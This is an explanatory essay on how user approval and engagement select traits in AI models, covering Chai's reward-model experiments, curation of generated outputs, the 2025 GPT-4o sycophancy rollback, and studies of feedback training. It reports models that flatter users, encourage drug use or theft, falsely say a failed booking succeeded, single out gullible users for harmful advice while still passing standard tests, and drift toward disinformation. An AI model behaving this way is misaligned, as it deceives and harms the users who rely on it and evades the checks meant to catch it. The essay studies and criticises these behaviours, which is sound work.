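Chai Research runs an app where people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023), Irvine, Boubert and colleagues described how the company explicitly targeted engagement. They considered engagement the right target for a chatbot meant to entertain, and measuring it cheaper than collecting rankings from contractors.

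The chatbot was a version of GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, further trained on novels. Each time a user sent a message, it wrote four replies, and a much smaller reward model picked the one to show. The company trained the reward models on 50 million partial conversations from the app and labelled the replies automatically. A reply counted as good under one rule if the user sent more messages afterwards, and under another unless the user pressed the button that asks for a different reply.

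In the most informative test, the company divided new users into groups, gave each group one of three reward models or none, and followed them for 30 days. Retention is the share of users who come back on a given day.

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in retention on day 30 |
|---|---:|---:|
| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
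| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These changes are relative to the group without a reward model. If 100 out of 1,000 users in that group came back on day 30, about 130 out of 1,000 would come back with the third reward model.

Conversation length and retention are both called engagement, but they can favour different replies. The reward model that lengthened conversations most raised retention least. People can also keep typing because a reply missed the point. Asking for another reply is a deliberate rejection, and a reward model trained on those rejections roughly doubled the gain in retention. Each figure has a margin of error of about 4.5 percentage points, so the difference between the first two rows is suggestive and the difference between the last two could be chance.

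Other tests lasted about twelve hours and measured only conversation length. A reward model trained on 12 million examples to predict whether users would continue a conversation increased conversation length by 51%. Star ratings were less useful because 84% of them were the maximum of four, and reward models trained on them increased length by at most about 10%. Delaying replies by one second shortened conversations by 3%, so a live test can favour a faster version over a better one.

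The paper by Irvine and colleagues is a company's report on its own product, and parts of it are unfinished, with an X in place of some numbers. They claim in the summary that conversation length rose by up to 70%, but the largest gain in their tables is 51%. They did not test whether the extra time benefited users.

The experiment also fell short of evolution, because selecting one reply out of four did not change the chatbot that wrote them, so the next four replies inherited nothing. Irvine and colleagues planned to add a "fly-wheel" that would retrain both the chatbot and the reward model on the latest conversations.

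### Retraining on the outputs that people pick

Users' choices can also influence the training of later models without anyone planning it. Midjourney, an image generator, offers four pictures for each request, and the user can ask for a larger copy of a favourite. A public dataset called JourneyDB collects these enlarged pictures. If a developer trains a new model on them, the new model learns from what users picked.

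Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, worked out what happens when this repeats. Their model of a round has three steps:

1. The current AI model produces *K* outputs at random.
2. A user picks one. The chance of picking output *x* is proportional to exp(*r*(*x*)), where the reward *r*(*x*) measures how much users like it.
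3. The developer trains the next model on the picked outputs alone, and it learns to produce them in exactly the proportions in which users picked them.

As *K* grows without limit, the share of each output follows a simple rule:

new share of *x* = old share of *x* × exp(*r*(*x*)) / average of exp(*r*)

The fraction on the right corresponds to *w*, the number of offspring, in Price's equation. Since the average is the same for every output, only differences in reward matter. Suppose a model draws equal numbers of sunsets and street scenes, and exp(*r*) is 1.5 for sunsets and 1 for street scenes. After one round the ratio is 1.5 to 1, so sunsets have 60% of the total. After ten rounds it is 1.5¹⁰, or about 57.7 to 1, and sunsets have 98%. The model now draws almost only sunsets because users liked them somewhat more in each round, though nobody asked for that result.

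Offering fewer pictures slows this down, because a user who sees only sunsets has to pick one, which gives sunsets no advantage in that choice. The exact version of the rule for a limited choice gives these shares of sunsets:

| Pictures offered | After 1 round | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 55% | 74% | 89% |
| 4 | 58% | 82% | 96% |
| Unlimited | 60% | 88% | 98% |

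Ferbach and colleagues proved that the average of exp(*r*) rises in each round by at least an amount proportional to its variance. Improvement therefore reduces the variety it depends on, and the process ends when all remaining outputs are equally well liked. They also showed that, when users choose among unlimited options, *t* rounds have the same effect as RLHF with a penalty of strength 1/*t* for moving away from the original model. People who pick pictures for their own use may therefore train a model much as paid raters do.

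Adding fresh data to each training set keeps the street scenes from disappearing, although users' preference for sunsets still shows. If half of each set is new photographs, split equally between sunsets and street scenes, and the other half is pictures that users picked from an unlimited choice, the share of sunsets settles at about 59%. If only a tenth is new, it settles at about 87%.

Ferbach and colleagues also proved a limit on how far the model can move from the fresh data, but their proof applies only when picked outputs make up less than 1/*K* of the training set. With four pictures to choose from, that is less than a quarter. Variety can survive above that level, as in the sunset example, but the proof doesn't guarantee it.

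Experiments tested the theory with small pictures in ten categories, such as planes and ships, and with an image classifier in place of users. When the classifier rewarded planes, they dominated within ten rounds. In another test, the classifier rewarded any picture it could identify with confidence. This reward didn't target any category, but some grew at the expense of others because the classifier was more confident about them. When real pictures made up two thirds of the training set, the categories stayed roughly equal and the average reward still rose.

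Fresh data gives less protection when some selectors want to mislead the developer. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) reports that a limited amount of real data did not offset choices an adversary had designed to misdirect the model.

The simple formula has selection and exact copying but no mutation. A kind of picture that starts with a share of zero stays at zero, so the process can only concentrate what the first model could already draw. Dawkins's insects could not have appeared this way. The formula also assumes the same fixed reward for every user. If half the users preferred street scenes as strongly as the other half preferred sunsets, and the developer trained one model on everyone's picks, the shares would stay equal.

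### From breeding pictures to training models

The case for applying lessons from interactive evolution to AI rests on four premises:

1. AI models and their answers vary.
2. Later models inherit traits from earlier ones.
3. Users' choices are the main filter on which traits continue.
4. The people who choose have the same weaknesses as people who breed pictures. They tire, and they judge by what they can see.

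If all four premises held, user-driven selection would make models more superficially appealing, eliminate traits that nobody pays attention to, and reach good designs partly by accident. Each premise holds to some extent, and their shortcomings affect these conclusions differently.

### Variation that already has a direction

The most obvious objection to the comparison is that mutations in a biomorph are random, whereas developers train AI models by gradient descent, in which each adjustment is aimed at a higher score.

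Selection doesn't require blind variation. Boudry and Friederich point out in *The Selfish Machine?* that Lewontin's conditions do not specify where variants come from. They think the choice of which variants to select matters more than their source, because even random variants evolve toward whatever an intelligent selector wants.

Directed variation can also strengthen the effect of a selector's bias. Suppose raters slightly prefer long answers. A breeder would have to wait for a mutation that produced longer answers, and might then lose it by chance. A developer using a reward model that has learned this preference can lengthen answers from the first round of training. Superficially appealing traits could therefore spread faster in AI models than in evolved pictures.

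The objection is stronger against the other conclusions. A population of 15 pictures drifts randomly because it has so few parents, while training that averages over many thousands of comparisons drifts little. The alien's eyes turned into wheels because mutation moved them at random, and such lucky accidents become rarer when every adjustment aims at a higher score. RLHF still involves chance, because the chatbot's answers to a prompt vary randomly before the reward model scores them, but the adjustment that follows isn't random.

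### What a new model inherits

A developer can train a new model from random connection strengths, so that it inherits none from the old model. Boudry and Friederich add that developers replace whole designs at once and borrow from competitors, so AI lineages become tangled, whereas biological lineages mostly branch. They argue that the more lineages tangle, the less useful the theory of natural selection becomes.

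But heredity only requires that offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble others, and copying connection strengths is just one way to pass on a resemblance. A new model may learn from the same ratings as its predecessor, or from the predecessor's own answers. Developers may also reuse a reward model, including its mistakes. The curation formula works without copying connection strengths, since the outputs users picked carry the preferred traits into the next model. These outputs can also carry traits from one company's model to another's.

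Open models, which anyone can download and train further, give better evidence because their publishers often record which model each one was trained from. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, analysed 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share them. Models from the same family had considerably more similar metadata (short descriptions listing details such as licence, language and task) than random pairs did.

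Laufer and colleagues also found that siblings were more alike than parents and children, which random mutation would not produce. Suppose a model has 100 traits and ten of them change at random in each child. Parent and child then share 90 traits, but two siblings share only about 81, because different traits have changed in each. The researchers inferred that the children had changed in similar ways. They call such one-way changes "drifts", although random drift has no consistent direction.

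Metadata entries are labels, so this is weaker evidence about how models behave. Two hobbyists who use the same software may produce similar labels for models that answer questions quite differently. The pattern still matters for Price's equation, because its second term, which covers imperfect copying, can outweigh selection when child models differ from their parents in a consistent direction. Predicting how such a lineage will evolve requires knowing what developers change as well as what users choose.

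### Filters before and after the user

Picbreeder shows its users every picture it draws, whereas AI users see only the models that a developer has decided to release. If a company shelves a version because it fails internal safety tests, users can never choose it.

Sims's interactive evolution program used a similar filter. It discarded slow expressions before anyone saw them, but users' taste still shaped the pictures that remained. A developer's veto applies only to faults the developer tests for, so it doesn't remove traits that users enjoy but the tests don't measure. Developers also need customers, so their choices may follow users' preferences, much as a kennel owner breeds dogs that sell.

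This reply has a limit, because developers can also decide against what users want. They can refuse requests that many users want fulfilled, or keep a less popular version because it is cheaper to run. A developer is more like a dog breeder who answers to safety inspectors, investors and several million buyers than an artist choosing alone among pictures on a screen. Users' choices are the main factor only when two versions are about equal in cost and in everything else the developer insists on.

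### Users who find out, and models that talk back

People usually choose a picture within seconds and have nothing more to learn about it, but someone who uses an AI model for work has to deal with its failures. A programmer may like a piece of code when she first reads it and find an hour later that it doesn't run. If she switches to another model because of this, her choice reflects a flaw that an immediate rating would have missed. Selection based on whether users come back can therefore correct some errors that selection based on ratings makes.

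The correction depends on whether the failure affects the user and whether the user recognises its source. A person who gets flattering advice about a business plan may lose money two years later and blame the market. Dog owners live with their dogs for a decade, yet Ghirlanda and colleagues found no link between a breed's popularity and its behaviour or lifespan. Retention was the better measure in Chai's experiment, but even there, users who returned on day 30 could have done so out of habit as well as satisfaction.

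The comparison with pictures is also too reassuring, because a chatbot can adapt to each person selecting it. It can praise the user who is about to rate it, argue that its mistake was reasonable, or learn from the conversation which tone that user prefers. A screen of biomorphs can shift a person's taste, but every viewer sees the same drawing, and a pigeon cannot defend its traits to a breeder.

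Boudry and Friederich consider the extreme case of a model that understands how people select and hides its motives to survive. They argue that such deception presupposes a selfish motive, so it can't explain where the motive came from. They add that deception would count as Darwinian only if it built up over many generations and developers did not select effectively against it.

An AI model can influence the people who select it without having any motive, selfish or otherwise. The discs in Reynolds's camouflage game, for example, came to match their background without any intention to hide. Agreeable answers can spread in the same way. If they also make users less likely to check them, users lose some of the knowledge that would have corrected their choice.

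### Domesticated, wild or something between

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that natural selection produces selfish behaviour and may become a dominant force in AI development, because competition weakens the measures people take to keep AI safe. He concluded that the most influential AI agents could then have selfish tendencies.

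Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but they point out that dog breeding does too, and it has produced many meek and obedient animals. Biologists usually class a population as domesticated if people control its reproduction. By that standard AI models are domesticated, since GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by copying itself and competing in the wild. In their view, Hendrycks defines natural selection broadly enough to include breeding, but draws a conclusion that only blind selection would support.

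They accept that domesticated AI systems can be dangerous. People have bred fighting dogs, and an army could select AI systems for lethality. They also agree with Hendrycks that AI systems which copied themselves and competed without human control, a state they call feral, would be a grave danger.

Hendrycks's stronger point is that competition can produce results that no company wants. Boudry and Friederich reply that aviation and nuclear power became safer in competitive industries, under pressure from customers, regulators and courts. They concede that AI has a wider range of uses and that its inner workings are harder to understand. The comparison applies best to failures like plane crashes, which everyone notices and investigators can trace, and is less reassuring about traits that users enjoy.

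Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry, two biologists and an AI researcher, drew a similar line in a paper on AI systems that can evolve. As The Living Library's *Evolvable AI* summarises it, people set the criteria and control reproduction in "breeder" scenarios, while in "ecosystem" scenarios selection arises from an open environment. But they found the comparison with farm animals too comforting, and Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, quotes and answers their objections:

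- **Many selectors.** Anyone can copy and alter an open model, so control is not central. They call this "less like husbandry and more like ecology". Boudry replies that medieval crops and dog breeds also came from thousands of separate and often unconscious decisions, and that diverse breeders make it less likely that all AI will converge on one type.
- **Engagement.** A company may select for docility, and platforms that build on its model may then select for engagement. Boudry agrees that this could do harm, as cigarettes do, but he attributes the harm to people who seek profit, not to blind evolution.
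- **Intelligence.** Farmers selected for milk or fur, which doesn't affect who is in control, while developers select AI for cognitive ability. Boudry points to chess programs, which have far surpassed every human player without becoming harder to control.

The chess programs are a weak answer to the point about influence on selectors, because they don't discuss their performance with the people who decide whether to keep them. He and Friederich themselves note in their paper that such programs have no conception of how people trained them.

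In his other two replies, he concedes most of what the argument about user-driven selection requires. Selection for engagement will produce models with the traits that engagement rewards, whether it counts as breeding or as evolution. The medieval farmers' decisions also fit Darwin's idea of unconscious selection. People can control reproduction completely without controlling what they are breeding. Müller and his co-authors ask "who was controlling whom" when people bred cannabis for a stronger drug. Boudry finds this wording misleading because the plant has no purposes, but growers who satisfy a craving may not have planned the result either.

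*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that people select AI for usefulness, so AI should become submissive or sycophantic rather than dominant. This is partly reassuring, because sycophancy, or flattering and agreeing at the expense of accuracy, is a much smaller danger than a struggle for power. But sycophancy is still worrying, and it is to be expected when users judge an answer by how it feels to receive it.

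The debate about wild AI has since moved to how much proof is needed to justify precautions. In *Reply to Boudry* (July 2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry appealed to the principle that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone measures against serious damage. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (2026), Rana and Singh asked for measurable criteria that regulators could use to recognize when a breeder scenario has begun to turn into an ecosystem.

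### Raters that never tire

A Picbreeder session is limited to about 300 pictures, but reward models have no similar limit. Chai's reward model scored four replies for every message, so it reached 300 scores after 75 messages from one user, and it would have scored the next reply as consistently as the first.

The people whose rankings train a reward model can still tire. Irvine and colleagues noted that contractors may have to rank tens of thousands of answers for a single system, which is slow and expensive. A contractor who grows careless late in the day may start to prefer the longer or more confident answer because that takes less effort than checking both. The reward model then learns this habit along with the careful judgements and applies it equally to every answer it scores.

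Replacing the human selector with a fixed reward model also removes boredom, which is partly a loss. A person who has read the same compliment thirty times may come to dislike it and so push the population toward something new, while a fixed reward model gives it the same score every time. Chai's users didn't tire of the filtered chatbot quickly, at least compared with the unfiltered one, since its retention advantage grew throughout the 30 days. But the app had many characters to talk to, and people may use one assistant for much longer than a month.

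The user's patience also limits how strongly a reward model can select. When Chai's chatbot wrote 16 replies instead of four for the reward model to choose from, conversations became about 14% longer, but the process took four times as much computation. More candidates can also mean a longer wait, so the company kept to four.

### Retired models and open branches

Stanley could breed a car from the alien face because Picbreeder had kept it. When a company retires a closed model, people outside the company can no longer build on it. The company may keep a copy that its staff could still build on, but they are fewer than the people outside and more likely to share the aims that led the company to retire the model.

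Models with open weights, meaning published connection strengths, are closer to Picbreeder's pictures, because the original stays available while other people make new versions from it. Laufer and colleagues counted 147 models over five generations in the family that began with IBM's Granite 3.1. Eighteen were derived directly from IBM's model. Thirteen of these were quantised copies, which store the same numbers less precisely to save memory, and the other five had further training. Only two of the 18, both with further training, were used to make further models.

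The people who build new models from an existing one may differ from the people who use it. On Hugging Face, the most downloaded model detects explicit images, while the model with the most derivatives is FLUX.1-dev, an image generator. A tool that already does its job may have millions of users without anyone having a reason to change it. Reproduction here depends on developers and hobbyists who see something to build on, and a model's popularity with users is only one of their reasons for choosing it.

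Their changes also follow common patterns. Licences changed in about 15% of 320,065 links between parent and child models, mostly toward fewer restrictions on use and sometimes in breach of the parent's terms. Models that supported many languages tended to have children that listed only English. A parent's documentation was on average about twice as long as its child's. Laufer and colleagues suggest that market demand and the habits of open-source developers explain these trends, but the records do not show why anyone made a change.

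Changes in a model's task are the most relevant to stepping stones, and are a little like a face becoming a car. The task changed in 23% of links. About 95% of these changes fit a single ordering of tasks, so few models went in an unexpected direction. But the ordering describes broad categories, so it would not show a surprising change within one, such as a poetry model proving a good starting point for a model that writes legal letters.

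Researchers could look for true stepping stones in the same records by finding the models that many people came to value, tracing each one's ancestors, and checking whether those ancestors did badly at the descendant's task when they first appeared. If a high proportion did, that would be a reason to keep old models available even after nearly everyone has stopped using them.

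## What approval and engagement have selected for in AI models

If people choose AI models by what they notice at once, they should favour pleasant models over accurate ones, so sycophancy is the obvious trait to look for. A sycophantic model may agree with a false claim. It may also praise a user's plans, feelings or conduct without saying anything a fact-checker could call false.

A model can be sycophantic without users having selected for it. It could have picked up agreeable habits from its initial training text, and Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) note in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that researchers are unsure how much sycophancy comes from later training on people's ratings. Users' choices are the cause only if people reward sycophantic answers and those rewards affect what the developer trains or releases. The answers count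 as superficially appealing only if the same people also value them less once they know more.

Approval and engagement need separate evidence, because users state a choice when they give a thumbs-up but not when they return to an app. Chai's experiment suggested that even two measures of engagement can favour different replies.

### Advice that takes the user's side

The most direct evidence that people reward sycophancy comes from experiments on personal advice. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) first measured how often 11 AI models endorsed what a user had done. On general requests for advice, human advisers endorsed the person's action in 39% of the answers that took a clear side, and the models' average was 47 percentage points higher. The study also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask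 whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong in every post, but the models told the writers they were not at fault in 51% of cases.

These rates leave out answers that took no clear side. A typical model gave a clear verdict on only 885 of the 3,027 general requests, so the high endorsement rate describes less than a third of its answers. The human advisers were also unusual, since they were newspaper columnists and Reddit users whose comments had received the most votes. Readers may have voted for those comments partly because they were blunt.

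Cheng and colleagues then ran two experiments with 1,604 people in total. In the first, people read about a conflict in which the forum had blamed the writer, imagined themselves as the writer, and read an AI answer that either took their side or agreed with the forum. In the second, people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers randomly assigned each person to a chatbot instructed to be sycophantic or one instructed not to be. The table gives the estimated effect of sycophancy on ratings from one to seven.

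| What people rated | Written conflict | Their own conflict |
|---|---:|---:|
| How far they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the answers | +0.64 | +0.46 |

People also trusted the sycophantic version more and were more willing to use it again. These effects held after the researchers controlled for personality, age and attitudes to AI, so the preference for agreement doesn't seem to be limited to a gullible minority.

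The preference was modest, at about half a point out of seven. But a developer who trains on millions of ratings can pick up a difference that small, just as a breeding program can accumulate slight preferences for a narrower jaw. Each person also saw only one version, so nobody compared two answers side by side. People might rate the flattering answer lower next to a franker one, or they might prefer it even more clearly.

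On engagement the evidence is weaker, because people said that they would come back and nobody counted whether they did.

The sycophancy in these experiments came from the researchers' instructions, not from users' choices. The experiments show that raters who are given both sycophantic and non-sycophantic answers will tend to push a model toward the sycophantic ones. Whether the appeal of those answers is superficial depends on what the participants would think later. In the second experiment, nobody heard the other person's side, and some participants may have been right not to apologise. An experimenter could show each participant the other person's account a week later and ask for a new rating. The appeal was superficial for participants who then rated the flattering answers lower.

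Cheng and colleagues found one likely mechanism. The sycophantic chatbot mentioned the other person in the conflict less often and said less about that person's point of view. A user who reads only the answer can't notice this omission.

### Four days in April

In April 2025, OpenAI trained a version of GPT-4o partly on users' approval, tested it on users, and released it to everyone who used ChatGPT. GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's model since May 2024, and OpenAI updated it every few months. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how these updates work. Engineers make many small changes to the training, test them separately, and combine the promising ones. During training, several reward signals score each answer for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like it. The signals' weights determine which answers the model becomes more likely to give.

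The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI had found these clicks useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users can also favour agreeable answers, and the company believed the combined changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

A small change in how a developer weights training signals can reverse the direction of training, even if users' taste stays the same. Suppose a frank answer scores one point higher than a flattering one on the main signal, but two points lower on users' clicks. If the main signal has a weight of 80% and clicks 20%, the frank answer leads by 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 points. If the main signal has a weight of 60% and clicks 40%, the flattering answer leads by 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points.

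In the checks before release, the finished model scored well on OpenAI's prepared tests, and the small group of users who tried it in a live test seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI did not require a test for sycophancy before a release, so it had to weigh the favourable results against a few testers' impressions, and it decided to release the model because of the results.

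The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached all users on Friday. Within two days, people were posting examples of absurd flattery. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday night and began to restore an earlier version on Monday 28 April, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI published its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on 29 April. The company said it had relied too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

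A New York Times investigation later reported what the company had left out about engagement. For *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. They reported that engineers made many candidate versions and kept the handful that scored highest for intelligence and safety. Four employees said that in live tests, users preferred the answers of one candidate, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it each day.

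The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to prolong conversations and validate the user. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy, but three employees told the reporters that the team had opened a discussion channel about it. In both accounts, people inside the company noticed something that the live test had missed.

Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, partly defends the decision. It argues that strange models are common during development, and that a company checking perhaps hundreds of signals before a release will find it hard to stop because a tester feels something is wrong.

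The company used approval twice in this case, first as a training signal and then in the live test. It used engagement only to compare finished candidates. Since both measures favoured HH, the case can't show what selecting on either one alone would have produced. Tracking return visits didn't correct the error, although it might have been expected to catch faults that a quick rating misses. A test lasting days or weeks may be too short for users to tire of flattery.

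Users' clicks were therefore a likely but unproven cause of the change. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and listed better memory and fresher data among the other possible contributors. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported more firmly that the company's teams traced the problem to too much weight on exchanges that users had liked. To settle the matter, OpenAI would have to publish a comparison of two versions that differed only in the click signal.

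It is also hard to tell whether users changed their minds. The people who complained on social media, whom Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe only as the most vocal users, were probably not the people who had clicked approvingly in the test. Still, once the model was released, people could see the answers other users received, while each tester had seen only her own. Someone who hears that her business idea is brilliant may be pleased until she sees that ChatGPT told another user that a café serving soggy cereal had potential. Flattery loses value when everyone receives it, and such a test cannot measure that loss.

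### The version that users wouldn't give up

The rollback left GPT-4o sycophantic because it restored a version from late March, known internally as GG, that was also sycophantic. Altman had written that the last couple of updates, which included GG, made the chatbot too flattering. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI kept GG because reverting to an older version would have lost GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

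GG's good and bad traits were linked, as short beaks and small feet were in Darwin's pigeons. The product stayed sycophantic after April partly because GG was more competent, so its continued sycophancy doesn't show that users kept choosing GG for the flattery.

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu the same day. The new model was less validating. Many users objected within hours, and on 8 August chief executive Sam Altman promised that paying subscribers could keep GPT-4o, as MacRumors' *ChatGPT Plus Users Can Keep Using GPT-4o After Complaints About GPT-5* (2025) reported. In a post reproduced in DigitPatrox's *ChatGPT-4o is coming back after massive GPT-5 backlash* (2025), he admitted that the company had underestimated how much people valued parts of GPT-4o, "even if GPT-5 performs better in most ways". OpenAI announced GPT-4o's return on 12 August,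 according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI restores GPT-4o access in ChatGPT after user complaints* (2025).

Some of these complaints were about lost work habits. OpenAI (2026) later said that subscribers had asked for GPT-4o's warmth and for more time to move creative projects to another model. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* reports that a Syracuse University researcher analysed posts from the campaign to keep the model and found clear emotional attachment in about 27% of them. That is a minority, even though people who post in a campaign are more committed than ordinary users.

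OpenAI announced on 29 January 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and did so on 13 February. Business and university customers could use it inside custom chatbots until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, and programmers could still use it through the company's developer service. OpenAI said it retired the model because use had declined, with only 0.1% of users still choosing it on a given day.

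That figure understates how popular the model was among people who could use it. Mint's *Inside OpenAI’s decision to kill the AI model that people loved*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal report, notes that only subscribers paying at least $20 a month had access, and they had to pick GPT-4o from a submenu for every new chat. Even so, 0.1% could mean hundreds of thousands of people. More than 20,000 people signed petitions. People briefed on the decision said the company also made it because it found the model's potential for harm difficult to contain.

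The same report helps explain where GPT-4o's manner came from. People involved in its training said that OpenAI had shown users millions of pairs of slightly different answers and trained updates to the model on their preferences. OpenAI staff credited the model with large increases in daily users in 2024 and 2025. This is the closest thing to a record of approval and engagement selecting for the same trait over a long period. But it was staff's opinion that the model caused the growth, and many other things about ChatGPT changed in those two years.

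Not all of GPT-4o's appeal was superficial in the sense used here. By February 2026, its remaining users had heard plenty about sycophancy, and many still wanted the model, much as some buyers choose a flat-faced dog knowing it may struggle to breathe. Others changed their minds once they knew more. Altman said in October 2025 that the model was causing some users harm "that they really didn't want", and by February 2026 a judge had combined 13 lawsuits over deaths and mental breakdowns among ChatGPT users.

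Those lawsuits contain allegations, and a count of cases can't show how much a model contributed. The Human Line Project, a support group, said that most of the 300 cases of delusion it had collected involved GPT-4o. GPT-4o was the default model for a long time, so it would appear in most cases even if every model were equally risky.

Heavy use is a doubtful sign that people benefit from a chatbot. In autumn 2024, researchers from OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for a month. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the people who used it most had, on average, the worst mental and social outcomes. Loneliness may lead people to use a chatbot more, or long use may make them lonelier. In either case, a developer who selected models by hours of use would give the most weight to the users who were, on average, doing worst.

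GPT-4o's influence also continued after its retirement. OpenAI wrote that feedback from users who admired GPT-4o had directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which had more personality and let users choose a friendlier tone. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the later GPT-5.3 Instant also reflected users' feedback on tone and conversational flow.

Engagement continued to matter in these decisions. In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users and that the company was facing its strongest competition yet. An accompanying memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. This goal gave the company a reason to follow users' tastes, whatever they were.

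### What a few easily pleased users can do

No outsider can rerun the GPT-4o update with the click signal removed. Williams and colleagues instead built a small version of the process, in which they knew exactly what the users rewarded. They began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model with safety training, and repeated four steps:

1. The model answered users in one of several settings, such as a request for advice or a flight booking.
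2. A second AI model, playing the user, judged each conversation.
3. The program kept the conversations with especially good or bad ratings, as a company might keep thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.
4. Training made answers like the well-rated ones more likely and answers like the badly rated ones less likely.

The method could reinforce a new behaviour only after it had appeared through random differences between answers and users had rewarded it, so it was closer to breeding than much AI training is. Yet within a few rounds the model learned to encourage users who wanted to take drugs or steal, and to agree with extreme political views. When a booking failed, it told the user that the booking had succeeded, because the simulated user couldn't see the error and disliked being told about errors.

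The results so far follow almost directly from the design, because the researchers made every simulated user reward this behaviour. In a harder test, they let only some users in the therapy-like setting reward bad advice, and described those users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. When 2% of users were like this, the model still learned to give them harmful encouragement while treating the other 98% properly.

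Treating the two groups differently also earns the highest total score. Suppose that 98 users out of 100 add a point for frank advice and subtract one for encouragement, and the other two do the reverse. A model that is frank with everyone scores 98 − 2 = 96, and one that encourages everyone scores −96. A model that can tell the groups apart and gives each what it prefers scores 100. Averaging many people's votes protects a population of pictures from an eccentric minority, but it doesn't protect a population of models that can respond differently to each voter.

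Williams and colleagues tried adding safety examples to the training data, but this did little, even when the examples made up three quarters of the data. They also had another model remove harmful conversations before training, which often helped. In the booking task, however, the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings and began to talk users out of their trips instead, for instance by mentioning the weather in New York. As with the camouflaged discs, removing the faults an inspector could see allowed a subtler one to emerge.

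Standard tests also missed much of the change. Scores for sycophancy and toxic language often barely changed after training. When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored no differently from the original, because the test questions rarely resembled the conversations in which the trained model misbehaved. Models trained with extra safety examples could score better than before while still giving harmful advice.

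The training method and the simulated users caused these traits, without any real person's choice. The experiment can't show how many real users reward bad advice, or whether they give such clear signs of it. The researchers considered it plausible that a small minority do reward it. Larger models from a different family, with up to 27 billion parameters, also learned harmful behaviour. The experiment does establish that a developer can't dismiss the danger by showing that most users have good judgement.

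### Competing for an audience

Users' approval may also favour falsehood when models compete to persuade. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. They gave the models real product descriptions, candidates' biographies and news articles to work from, and told them to stay truthful. For each item, a model wrote two versions, and GPT-4o-mini played 20 different people choosing between them. The researchers trained the model on the version that most of the 20 preferred. In a second method, they also trained it to predict the simulated audience's comments.

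They summed up the results in pairs of percentages, such as a 7.5% gain in social media engagement that came with 188.6% more disinformation. The underlying rates, shown in the table as the percentage of messages with each fault, are less dramatic. Another AI model estimated them from 1,024 new items per task.

| Fault | Qwen before | Trained on winners | Winners and comments | Llama before | Trained on winners | Winners and comments |
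|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Misleading sales pitch | 0.91 | 1.43 | 1.27 | 2.28 | 2.41 | 2.60 |
| Populist campaign statement | 26.69 | 30.01 | 29.87 | 23.02 | 24.45 | 24.97 |
| Disinformation in a campaign | 5.70 | 6.97 | 7.23 | 5.08 | 6.41 | 6.41 |
| Post encouraging harm | 1.60 | 1.69 | 1.86 | 0.98 | 1.24 | 1.37 |
| Disinformation in a post | 1.66 | 3.97 | 4.79 | 7.78 | 6.64 | 5.53 |

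Faults became more common in 18 of the 20 comparisons, so the direction is fairly consistent, but a large percentage increase can reflect a small change. Qwen's misleading pitches rose by 57% when it trained on winners, which was about five more pitches out of 1,024. Some of the headline pairs also combine results that don't belong together, because they come from different training methods or models. The 6.3% gain in sales came from Llama trained on winners alone, while the 14% rise in deceptive marketing came from Llama trained on winners and comments. For elections, the gain in votes came from Llama, and the rises in disinformation and populism came from Qwen.

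Two results make it doubtful that audiences were always rewarding the faults. Qwen's pitches became more misleading after training on winners, though they were hardly more persuasive, beating its earlier pitches in about 50.1% of contests. Llama's posts became more popular and contained less disinformation. Training a small model on its own writing may make it careless with facts even if the audience doesn't favor errors. In one published example, the number of people killed in a bombing changed from 78 to 80, which would hardly have attracted more readers. In Price's equation, such errors would belong to the term for imperfect copying. Training other models on randomly picked messages would show how much of the rise in faults came from selection, as random choice did for the simulated robots.

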